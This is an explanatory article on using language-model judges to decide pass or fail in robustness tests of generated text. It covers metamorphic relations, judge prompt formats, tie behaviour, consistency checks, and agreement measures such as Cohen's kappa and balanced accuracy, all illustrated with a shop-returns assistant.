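# Language model judges as oracles for robustness verdicts: how they decide and how far they can be trusted

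## Why a robustness test for generated text needs a judge

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text and writes text in reply to whatever a user types. Companies build these models into shop assistants, search tools and medical software. Users of these products misspell words, paste in stray characters and phrase the same question in many ways. A robustness test measures how much this variation harms the answers. The tester changes an input slightly, in a way that should not matter, and checks whether the system still behaves acceptably. This check is hard to automate when the system writes free text, because many different answers may be acceptable. Testers therefore often use another language model, called a judge, "autograder" or "LLM-as-a-judge", to read the answers and return a verdict.

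### The steps of a robustness test

The international standards body ISO (2021), in its overview of methods for neural networks, defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Nobody can test any circumstances, so a tester picks one kind of change, a perturbation, and measures what it does. Take a shop that accepts returns for 30 days if the customer has the receipt, and that has put an assistant on its website. To find out whether typos upset the assistant, a tester would go through these steps:

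1. Choose inputs. The tester collects questions of the kind customers send, among them "Can I return a lamp after 20 days?"
2. Perturb them. A short program swaps neighbouring letters and produces "Can I retrun a lmap after 20 dyas?"
3. Run the assistant on both versions and keep the two answers together as an answer pair.
4. Decide, for each answer pair, whether it passes or fails.
5. Compare the share of failures with a threshold, say 5%, and declare the assistant robust to typos if the share is lower.

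Testers have to set the threshold before they see the results, because a tester who has already seen a failure rate of 6% can choose a limit of 7% to make the system pass. ISO's workflow therefore starts with the goals and metrics, and a draft standard in the same series, ISO/IEC 24029-3 from ISO (2025), also calls for setting the threshold before the assessment.

Most of these steps are routine, but a test of generated text can go wrong at the deciding step, and mistakes there directly affect the result. Suppose the tester runs 500 answer pairs and records 30 failures. The failure rate is 6%, so the assistant misses the threshold. If 10 of those 30 pairs were in fact fine, and the tester missed no real failures, the true rate is 4% and the assistant should have passed.

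One line of code is enough to decide whether a classifier, a system that gives each input one label from a fixed list, passes a robustness test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a method called CheckList for testing language software, describes an invariance test, in which the tester makes a change that should not affect the label, such as adding a typo or swapping one place name for another, and expects the same prediction. In a related test, the label should move in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. In both tests, a program can compare the two labels without anyone needing to know which was correct.

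The shop's assistant writes sentences. Say it replies to the clean question with answer A, and consider two replies it might give to the misspelt one:

- Answer A: "Yes, within 30 days with the receipt."
- Answer B: "Sure, you have 30 days to bring it back if you kept your receipt."
- Answer C: "Yes, within 30 days."

A program that compares the answers character by character would fail both B and C. It would also fail many pairs in which the tester had perturbed nothing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, even at settings that always select the most probable next piece of text.

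B has the same content as A and is equally acceptable, meaning that both meet the requirements of the task whatever their wording. C is harder to judge, because a customer who reads it may turn up without a receipt. It passes if the shop only requires the assistant to say whether a return is possible and until when, but fails if the shop requires every condition of the return. Comparing A and C cannot settle whether C passes, so the tester needs a stated requirement and something that can apply it to a sentence nobody has seen before.

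### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before language models. They call whatever decides whether a test has passed or failed an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978. The oracle problem is that inputs are easy to generate, but there is often no practical, trustworthy way to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

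Barr and colleagues define an oracle *D* as a function that takes a record *a* of a system's inputs and outputs and returns true or false. They compare it with a hypothetical ground truth oracle *G* that is always right. *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), meaning that everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), meaning that it accepts everything acceptable. In a robustness test, an unsound oracle passes some bad answers (missed failures), and an incomplete one fails some good answers (false alarms). In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete. Barr and colleagues also allow for probabilistic oracles, which return a number between 0 and 1, for cases where the tester can accept some imprecision. This looser definition is the more useful one for judges.

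When no specification or automatic check exists, a person has to judge the output. People do this well because they know norms and expectations that were never written into a specification, but they are slow and expensive. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that relying on people is impractical for language models in particular, because failures can be rare and subtle, small changes of phrasing matter, and real confidence may require tests on millions of inputs. Hiring people to write the right answer for each input is often not feasible, and they may disagree about the right answers to open-ended questions.

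Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test a program without knowing the correct answers. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large and the program reports a shortest distance of 34 from point *c* to point *a*, checking that no shorter route exists is about as hard as the original problem. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from *a* to *c* must also be 34, so the tester can swap the two ends, run the program again and compare. The tester can also pick a point *b* on the reported route and have the program find the distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a*, which must add up to 34. In the example, these extra runs together expose a bug without the tester needing to know the true distance.

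A metamorphic relation is a property of this kind, one that must hold between the outputs for related inputs if the program is correct. The relation has to be true of the problem being tested. In a network with one-way links, for example, swapping the ends can change the correct output, so a tester who used this relation would report bugs that do not exist.

A robustness test fits the pattern. If *x* is the clean question, *x*′ the misspelt one and *f* the system, the relation for a classifier is *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′). *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a tool that runs such tests on language models, and gives an example with GPT-4o. The model received the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", a question about which geological features glaciers form, and an instruction to reply "unknown" if the sentence did not contain the answer. It replied "unknown".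 After the tool added extra spaces to the input, the model replied "cirque". Extra spaces should not change the answer, so the tool reported a failure without needing to work out which reply was correct. Cho and colleagues hold that "unknown" was correct, because the sentence names the place where a glacier forms and not a thing that glaciers make.

Comparing two answers without knowing the right one can miss errors. If the shop's assistant had promised 60 days in reply to both versions of the lamp question, both answers would be wrong, but comparing them would not reveal the error. Catching it requires the shop's actual policy. Barr and colleagues class metamorphic testing as a partial oracle for this sort of reason.

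### Comparing two free-text answers

"Unknown" and "cirque" are short and obviously different, and two distances are either equal or not. With sentences, the relation becomes *f*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*′), where ≈ means "equally acceptable", and nearly all the difficulty of the test lies in deciding whether two outputs meet that condition.

Where answers must be compared by meaning, Cho and colleagues use a similarity score. A small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and the score measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. By default, the tool treats two answers as equivalent at a score of 0.8. This copes with some rewording, but the cut-off is the same whether the answers differ in a pleasantry or in a condition of sale, such as this shop's rule of turning people away without a receipt. Terragni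 concedes that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle", and the score is fallible. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 reported violations by hand, only about 62% were real.

Metamorphic testing removes the need for a correct answer in advance, but for free text it creates a need for a correct comparison, so the oracle problem returns. Zheng and colleagues explain that a relation that is too weak misses failures, while one that is too strong produces false alarms. In the lamp example, "both answers contain the same words" is far too strong and fails B. "Both answers begin with some form of yes" is too weak for a shop that cares about receipts, since it lets C through. "Both answers state every condition of the return" is about right, but checking it requires reading the answers.

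The comparison also has to take the question into account. When a typo turns "20 days" into "40 days", the correct answer becomes "no", so two contradictory answers are both acceptable. The problem is that the perturbation changed the correct answer, which cannot be detected by comparing only the answers.

### Word overlap, human raters and judges

For years, the usual automatic method was to measure how many words or short word sequences an output shares with a reference answer written by a person, as BLEU and ROUGE do. Such scores are fast and cost almost nothing. But Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, note that they often miss differences in meaning and break down when the phrasing varies, as it does from one answer to the next in a robustness test.

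A simple member of this family is the word-overlap F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. It runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1. In an example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), "The early Polish state" and "Poland" score 0 even though they mean the same thing as answers to the question.

The scores for the lamp answers are even worse. A has 7 words and C has 4, all of which also occur in A, so the pair scores 8/11, or 0.73. B has 14 words and shares only "30", "days" and "receipt" with A, so that pair scores 6/21, or 0.29. If the shop insists on the receipt, this ranking is wrong, because B keeps that condition and C omits it. No cut-off can fix this, because any cut-off low enough to pass B also passes C.

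A human rater could judge each of these pairs in seconds, and Dev and colleagues still call expert human graders the gold standard, but there are too many pairs to grade by hand. Cho and colleagues' evaluation of three models involved 561,267 test executions. A rater who read one answer pair a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than four and a half years to read that many, and the tester would want the work repeated after every change to the system.

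Judges fill this gap. A judge is a language model instructed to score, compare or classify a language model's output. The shop's instructions might contain the two questions, the two answers and a sentence such as "An answer passes if it says that the customer can return the lamp, gives the 30-day limit and mentions the receipt." Given that sentence, a good judge passes B and fails C, but it passes both if the shop deletes the words about the receipt. The shop doesn't have to write a new comparison program or train a new model, and its manager can read the requirement in plain language and object to it.

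Judges also save money and time. Dev and colleagues report that their best method takes less than a thousandth of the money and time that nonexpert human graders require. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. The guide lists scale and consistency as the attractions of automatic grading, which it says is often done by an LLM. Consistency here means that a tester can have the same grader apply the same criteria to every system, which is hard to arrange with a changing group of human raters.

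The judge's verdict can still be wrong. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* used a small model as its judge because it was fast, and compared it with a much larger model from the same family. The two differed by only 1.4% in accuracy on average, but the small judge tended to be stricter, particularly in marking less obvious rewordings as incorrect. In a robustness test, such an error is a false alarm. If the assistant answers a misspelt question correctly but in less obvious wording and the judge fails it, the measured failure rate goes up even though the customer got a good answer.

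## How a judge decides whether two answers are equally acceptable

A judge receives and returns text, so to get a robustness verdict, a tester has to write a prompt that contains the answers and apply a rule that turns the judge's reply into a pass or a fail. The verdict depends on the prompt and the rule as well as the model. Two testers can give the same answer pair to the same judge and reach opposite verdicts if one asks which answer is better and the other asks whether each answer meets the shop's requirements.

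### Pairwise comparison with a tie allowed

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and either picks the better answer or calls a tie. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used a typical prompt, instructing the model to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and ignore the order and length of the answers. The judge must explain its view and then give its verdict (first answer, second answer or tie) as a code that a short program can extract.

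Some prompts offer five verdict codes, which let the judge say whether an answer is slightly or significantly better. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) converts such verdicts into scores that range from 2 for a clear win to −2 for a clear loss, with 0 for a tie.

The tester still has to convert these codes into a pass or a fail. The simplest rule is to pass a pair of answers only if the judge calls a tie. In the lamp example, answer A to the clean question was "Yes, within 30 days with the receipt." If the misspelt question produced B ("Sure, you have 30 days to bring it back if you kept your receipt"), the judge might call a tie, but it might also prefer A because it is shorter or B because it is friendlier. Either preference is reasonable but would make the tester record a false alarm. If the misspelt question produced C ("Yes, within 30 days"), the judge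 would probably prefer A because it mentions the receipt, and the pair would fail.

A more lenient rule fails the pair only if the judge rates the answer to the misspelt question as worse. B then passes if the judge rates it higher for friendliness and fails if the judge rates A higher for brevity, so the verdict still depends on a preference unrelated to the shop's requirements.

The standard prompt also leaves out information that a robustness test needs. It has room for only one question, but the test has two. A tester who enters only the clean question will get wrong verdicts whenever a typo has changed "20 days" to "40 days". The prompt has no place for the shop's returns policy either. In the baseline setting of *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), the judge receives only the user's instruction and the two candidate answers, so it could not determine whether this shop accepts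 returns for 30 days or 60.

### Separate scoring against a rubric

The tester can instead show the judge one answer at a time and ask for a score. With a template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes out its reasoning, then gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A program then extracts the number. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) describes a program that takes the last whole number in the reply. If the reply does not end with a number from 1 to 10, the program queries the judge again, up to three attempts in all.

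A rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain, leaves less to the judge's discretion than a broad criterion such as "helpfulness". The shop could award one point for saying that the customer can return the lamp, one for the 30-day limit and one for the receipt. A and B would then score 3, and C, which leaves out the receipt, would score 2. With a cut-off of 3, only A and B pass. If the shop does not need the assistant to mention receipts, it can delete that point and lower the cut-off to 2, and C will pass too.

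Scoring the answers separately also reveals errors they share, such as a promise of 60 days in reply to both versions of the question. A pairwise judge would call a tie, but with the rubric both answers lose the point for the 30-day limit and fail. The typo did not cause this failure, so the tester should count such pairs separately from those in which only the misspelt question got a bad answer.

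### Comparison with a reference answer

In the third format, the judge compares the assistant's answer with a correct answer written in advance. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this is particularly useful for factual tasks where the judge may not have reliable knowledge. The shop's reference might be "You can return the lamp within 30 days of purchase if you have the receipt." The judge then answers yes or no to a question such as "Does the answer give the same conditions as the reference?" B passes and C fails. An answer that promises 60 days also fails, even if the assistant gives the same answer both times.

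The verdict depends a good deal on how the tester words that yes-or-no question. If the tester asks whether the answer contradicts the reference, C passes, because leaving out the receipt doesn't contradict anything. Too much detail in the reference can make a judge fail acceptable answers. For example, if the reference adds that customers can bring the lamp to any branch, a strict judge will fail A and B for not mentioning branches.

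References bring back some of the work that metamorphic testing was meant to avoid, because a person has to know the right answer. But in a robustness test, one reference can serve every harmless variation of a question. A tester who makes 50 misspelt versions of the lamp question needs only one reference, provided that no typo has changed the number of days. The tester could also use the assistant's answer to the clean question as the reference, which takes no extra work, but then an error that appears in both answers again goes unnoticed.

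The table shows what a judge that makes no mistakes would return in each format.

| Reply to the misspelt question | Pairwise, only a tie passes | Rubric, every point needed | Reference, same conditions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, all conditions in other words | Passes only if the judge has no preference between A and B | Passes | Passes |
| C, where the shop wants the receipt mentioned | Fails | Fails | Fails |
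| C, where the shop does not need it mentioned | Fails, because A is still more complete | Passes once the shop deletes the receipt point | Passes once the shop deletes the receipt from the reference |
| "60 days", given in reply to both questions | Passes as a tie | Fails | Fails |

### Why preference is the wrong question

The pairwise column gives wrong verdicts even with a perfect judge, because preference depends on how the two answers compare with each other, while acceptability depends on whether each one meets the requirements of the task. A judge may rightly prefer A to B when both are acceptable. For example, most people prefer a clear, polite answer to a clear, curt one, but a shop testing how its assistant handles typos has no reason to record a failure when the assistant is curt. A judge may also rightly call a tie between two unacceptable answers.

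Let *q*(*x*) be the quality of an answer *x*, and let *acc*(*x*) be true if *x* meets the requirements. A judge that makes no mistakes calls a tie when *q*(*x*) = *q*(*y*), but two answers are equally acceptable when *acc*(*x*) and *acc*(*y*) are both true. Neither condition implies the other, so no rule for interpreting pairwise verdicts can determine whether both answers are acceptable.

A tester can still keep both answers in one prompt by asking the judge for two separate verdicts. The prompt would contain both customer questions, both answers and the shop's requirements, and the tester would ask whether each answer meets the requirements of its own question. A preference for one answer would then not affect the result.

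Preferences are still useful in robustness testing. If a judge favours a system's answers to clean questions far more often than its answers to misspelt ones, typos are making the answers worse, even if every answer is still good enough. A tester should report this drop in average quality separately from the failure rate.

### What the relation "equally acceptable" should satisfy

The notation *x* ~ *y* means that *x* and *y* are equally acceptable. An acceptable answer should match itself, so *x* ~ *x*. If a tester gives the judge answer A twice and the judge fails the pair, the tester can tell without a human label that the judge has made a mistake. This rule applies only to acceptable answers. Two copies of "60 days" are identical, but neither is acceptable in this shop.

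The order of the answers should not matter either, so if *x* ~ *y*, then *y* ~ *x*. Judges often break this rule because their verdicts can depend on which answer comes first in the prompt.

Equal acceptability may also be transitive, meaning that if *x* ~ *y* and *y* ~ *z*, then *x* ~ *z*, depending on how the tester defines "equally acceptable". If it means that both answers satisfy the same fixed list of requirements, the relation is transitive, because the first match shows that *x* satisfies the list and the second shows that *z* does.

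A judge's verdicts are no longer transitive once the tester lets it accept small differences between answers. Suppose a shop has four conditions for a return: the receipt, the original box, an unused product and no sale items. The tester tells the judge to pass a pair if one answer leaves out at most one condition that the other includes. If the judge follows this instruction correctly, an answer with all four conditions matches an answer with three, and that answer matches one with two of those three, but the answer with four does not match the answer with two.

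Similarity scores with a cut-off, such as LLMORPH's 0.8, behave the same way. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that represent the two answers. If three vectors lie in one plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.87 and match, while the outer two have a cosine of 0.5 and do not.

This matters when a tester adds typos to a question one at a time. If the judge compares each answer only with the previous one, every step may pass even though the last answer has lost most of what the first one contained. The tester should therefore compare every answer with the original answer or, better, with the requirements. Transitivity also matters for ranking systems. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* examines the common shortcut of comparing every system with one "anchor" system instead of with every other system, and assumes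 that transitivity holds "at least to some extent".

### How often judges call two answers equal

A judge that scores two answers separately often gives them the same score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models separately score two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-4 had ranked the responses in each pair as unequal. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the higher score to GPT-4's preferred response in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as agreement raised the figure to 92.6%, so the two scores were the same in 42.5% of pairs. On a scale from 1 to 10, the same calculation gives 27.1%.

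A tie of this kind may be correct in a robustness test, because GPT-4 had only ranked one answer above the other, and both could still be acceptable. However, the scores bunch near the top of the scale. Some judges in Girrbach and colleagues' study gave even the rejected responses an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10, so a cut-off of 7, which sounds demanding, would pass many of them.

The scores also changed from run to run. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score each response 10 times, with the model's usual randomness in choosing words. For the most consistent judges, 70–80% of scores matched the judge's most frequent score for that response, compared with 40–50% for the least consistent. Whether this changes the robustness verdict depends on the cut-off. An answer that scores 8 in seven runs and 7 in three always passes a cut-off of 6, but fails a cut-off of 8 in three runs.

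One remedy is to use the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score before it writes one down. The score is then the weighted average

*S* = Σ *n* × *p*(*n*),

where *n* runs over the numbers on the scale and *p*(*n*) is the probability that the judge writes *n*. If a judge gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, the score is 8.4 every time. Girrbach and colleagues found that such scores distinguished responses as well as ordinary ones or better. But two answers almost never get exactly the same fractional score, so a tester who wants to compare them has to choose a tolerance, and with a tolerance transitivity fails again. A cut-off for each answer avoids this.

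Judges can behave very differently when they compare two answers side by side than when they score each one separately. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that two responses received identical separate scores in 67% of pairs. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs side by side, it almost always picked a winner, although the prompt allowed ties. This helped in that study, which was about selecting the best of several answers. In a robustness test where only ties pass, the same behaviour would fail nearly every pair.

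But pairwise judges do not always avoid ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) gave models two passages and asked which was more relevant to a search query. When the models picked a winner, they were right at least 85% of the time, but they called a tie in about 24% to over 45% of cases in which one passage was better. They did so more often when the difference in relevance was smaller. In the lamp example, such a judge might call A and C a tie and overlook the missing receipt.

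A high tie rate can be good or bad, so *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests judges on several kinds of pairs. In some, the answers have the same content and differ only in whether they display something that looks like a citation, so a tie is correct. In others, one answer is moderately better, and a tie means that the judge can no longer detect the difference. A tester can check a robustness judge the same way, using both rewordings that should pass and answers that should fail because they omit a condition.

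### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether models recognise equally good answers. The benchmark is mainly for reward models, which are trained to score each answer's quality and help to train other language models, but it also covers ordinary language models acting as judges. One of its six parts, Ties, consists of 102 prompts that the researchers created by hand with some help from AI models. An example is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones. A good judge should have no strong preference between "red" and "green", but should clearly prefer both to an incorrect answer.

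The score for this subset combines two conditions:

1. Every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect answer.
2. The gap between the correct and the incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Suppose a judge gives "green" 9, "red" 8 and "brown" 3. Both correct answers score at least 5 points above the incorrect one and only 1 point apart, so the judge meets both conditions. A judge that gives them 9, 5 and 4 meets only the first. Its order is acceptable, but the gap between the two correct answers is four times the gap between "red" and the wrong answer.

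Scores varied widely among the language models that Malik and colleagues used as judges. The best version of LMUnit, a model specialised in evaluation, scored 90.6 out of 100. Among general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2. The two Claude models had similar overall scores on the benchmark, 76.5 and 75.4, so a tester who chose between them on that basis would have missed a 16.5-point difference in the ability that matters most here.

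The subset still differs from a robustness test in two ways. Its questions have short answers that are clearly right or wrong, whereas C is correct but incomplete. Its score also depends only on the differences between the judge's ratings. A judge that gives "green" and "red" 4 points each and "brown" 1 point meets both conditions, but it would fail every correct answer if the cut-off were 7.

Some later studies of judges leave this subset out. Lail and Markham exclude it because it uses a different evaluation protocol, and *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) excludes it because it does not fit the study's setting. This is reasonable when the judge must find the single best of four answers, but it means that these studies don't test whether a judge recognises equally acceptable answers.

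Lail and Markham count any tie for first place as an error. With one score per answer, GPT-5.4 produced ties in 20.4% of cases. When they averaged eight scores per answer, the share fell to 4.5%, and accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%. Averaging reduces random variation, so it should help a robustness test as well. But it also makes exact ties rarer between equally good answers, since two averages of eight noisy scores seldom match. A tester who copies the method should therefore apply a cut-off to each average rather than require the averages to be equal.

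### What consistency can show without human labels

Feng and colleagues built Sage to test judges without relying on human raters, who are slow and often disagree. Sage checks whether a judge's verdicts contradict each other. It has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers twice, once in each order, so a full run takes 19,500 judgments.

The answers come in two sets. In the easy set, six models of very different ability each wrote one answer. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The hard set is closer to a robustness test, where both answers also come from one system and often differ only slightly.

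Sage has two measures. Let *J*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the judge prefers *x*, −1 if it prefers *y* and 0 for a tie. The first measure, pair instability, is the share of pairs where the verdict changes when the answers swap places, i.e. *J*(*x*, *y*) ≠ −*J*(*y*, *x*). The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking from best to worst, with ties allowed.

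Feng and colleagues tested 13 models. The table gives the results for the most consistent one, the least consistent one on the hard set, and GPT-5-Chat.

| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy | Unstable pairs, hard | Changes needed per question, easy | Changes needed per question, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |

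The second measure largely overlaps with the first. An unstable pair contains two contradictory verdicts, so at least one of them has to change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, 25% of the 15 pairs are unstable, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes. For GPT-5-Chat, unstable pairs account for 6.54 of the 6.70 changes. Most apparent failures of transitivity therefore come from the judge changing its verdict on a single pair when the order changes or the judge runs again.

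In Sage, Feng and colleagues also compared the two verdict formats. Each judge scored every answer on its own twice, and they checked whether the answer with the higher average score also won the pairwise comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, the formats agreed on 77.7% of easy pairs but only 41.5% of hard ones. Tied scores may explain part of the gap. Even so, a tester who switches formats mid-project should not expect the old and new failure rates to be comparable.

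Contradictions are good evidence against a judge. If a judge prefers A when A comes first and B when B comes first, at least one verdict is wrong. Across the 13 models, those with more contradictions also made more errors on benchmarks with known answers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was about 0.8 for one benchmark and 0.9 for another.

The absence of contradictions proves much less. A judge that calls every pair a tie is perfect by both measures, because its verdicts never change with the order of the answers and they fit a ranking in which all the answers are equal. Used as an oracle that passes ties, it would pass every broken answer. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would also be perfect, since answers can be ranked by length. The second measure also penalises some verdicts that may be correct. Sage counts a fault if *x* ties with *y*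 and *y* ties with *z*, but *x* beats *z*, although such verdicts are to be expected when a tie means only that two answers are close enough.

Writing its own rubric can make a judge more consistent but less accurate. Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, which reduced pair instability by 16.1%. They conclude that without a fixed rubric, judges shift their criteria depending on which answers they are comparing. But when Yue and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write its own rubric for each question in RewardBench 2, its accuracy at finding the best answer fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stayed at about 68%. In a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures, the most common problem was that the rubric lacked a necessary criterion, because the model had written it from the question alone.

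The question "Can I return a lamp after 20 days?" does not mention receipts, so a judge that writes its own rubric from it may omit the receipt requirement and pass answer C every time, whichever order the answers appear in. Someone who knows the shop's returns policy therefore has to write the rubric.

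## How closely judges agree with human raters

Even with a good rubric, a judge can give wrong verdicts. The usual check is to have people label a sample of answer pairs, run the judge on the same pairs and count how often the verdicts match. The match rate is easy to misread because, when failures are rare, a judge that misses nearly all of them can still match people on nearly every pair.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

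Suppose the shop's staff label 100 answer pairs from the typo test, and the judge then gives its own verdicts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pass | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Staff fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which the judge and the human give the same verdict, here (86 + 4)/100, or 90%. The judge still missed six of the ten real failures, and four of the eight answers it marked as failures were acceptable.

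Most of the agreement comes from the fact that both the staff and the judge pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the staff and the judge kept their pass rates but gave verdicts at random. Both would pass a pair with probability 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828 and fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008, so chance agreement is 83.6%. Kappa is then 0.064/0.164, or 0.39, which means the judge achieves 39% of the improvement over chance that perfect agreement would bring.

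Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) notes that opinions differ on how to interpret the values in between, but describes anything above 0.8 as strong and anything above 0.6 as moderate. A kappa of 0.39 is well below both thresholds.

A judge that passes every pair without reading it agrees with the staff on the 90 acceptable pairs, so its raw agreement is also 90%. Its chance agreement is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 90%, so its kappa is 0. The two judges have the same raw agreement, although the first finds four failures and the second can never find any.

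### Why robustness tests suffer most

The problem gets worse as failures become rarer, and failures are rare in most robustness tests worth running. The shop's threshold was a 5% failure rate, so an assistant that passes produces at least 19 acceptable pairs for every failure.

The next table shows a much better judge, which reports 90% of true failures (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of acceptable pairs (its specificity). Only the share of true failures in the sample changes from row to row.

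| True failures in the sample | Raw agreement | Raw agreement if a judge passes everything | Kappa of the good judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 90% | 0.74 |
| 2% | 94.9% | 98% | 0.40 |

In the last row, a tester who chose by raw agreement would pick the judge that passes everything. Kappa avoids that mistake, but it falls from 0.85 to 0.40 even though the judge recognises each kind of pair exactly as well as before. The fall reflects a larger share of false alarms among the failures the judge reports. In 1,000 pairs with 20 failures, it finds 18 of them and raises 49 false alarms. But a tester who saw kappa drop after the assistant had improved might wrongly conclude that the judge had got worse.

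*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* leaves out kappa because its checks with human raters use deliberately lopsided sets, in which most examples should get the same label. Kappa can fall sharply on such sets even when raw agreement is high, a paradox Cicchetti and Feinstein described in 1990. The paper instead reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently.

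Those alternatives are reasonable for showing that annotators reached a consensus, but poor for choosing a robustness judge. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so in the shop's sample of 100 pairs it is 0.80 both for the judge that found four failures and for the judge that passes everything. AC1 is slightly higher for the judge that passes everything, at 0.89 against 0.88.

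### Balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the shop's sample, the first judge has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95.6%, so its balanced accuracy is 67.8%. The judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The good judge in the second table has a balanced accuracy of 92.5% in every row, because neither sensitivity nor specificity depends on how common failures are.

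Collot and colleagues also object to kappa on principle, because it measures how consistently two raters label items, whereas a tester choosing a judge wants to know how often the judge gives the correct verdict. This argument is convincing when the human labels are correct, but they aren't always.

Their case for balanced accuracy rests on what happens when a tester compares two systems. If *x* is the true failure rate, the rate that the judge reports is

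*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

When the true failure rate changes, the reported rate changes by that amount multiplied by *J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1. This multiplier, called Youden's *J*, equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order. For the judge that missed six of the ten failures, *J* is 0.36. If an update to the assistant cut the true failure rate by 5 points, the rate reported by that judge would fall by only 1.8 points.

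One of their examples has two judges and 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which are violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa (calculated from the counts) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Raw agreement and kappa favour B, while balanced accuracy favours A, which Collot and colleagues call the better judge. A's advantage is small at this failure rate. Its reported rate responds more strongly to a real change, but its extra false alarms add random variation that almost cancels this benefit. A also reports 196 violations and B reports 116, when there are actually 83. If a tester compared the reported rate directly with a threshold of 15%, A, unlike B, would fail a system that should pass. A tester using A therefore has to correct the reported rate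 for the judge's errors.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that was best at ranking five systems in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% when choosing by raw agreement. The simulation drew each judge's error rates at random from the full range, so many judges were worse than a coin toss. The gap may be different among judges a tester would seriously consider.

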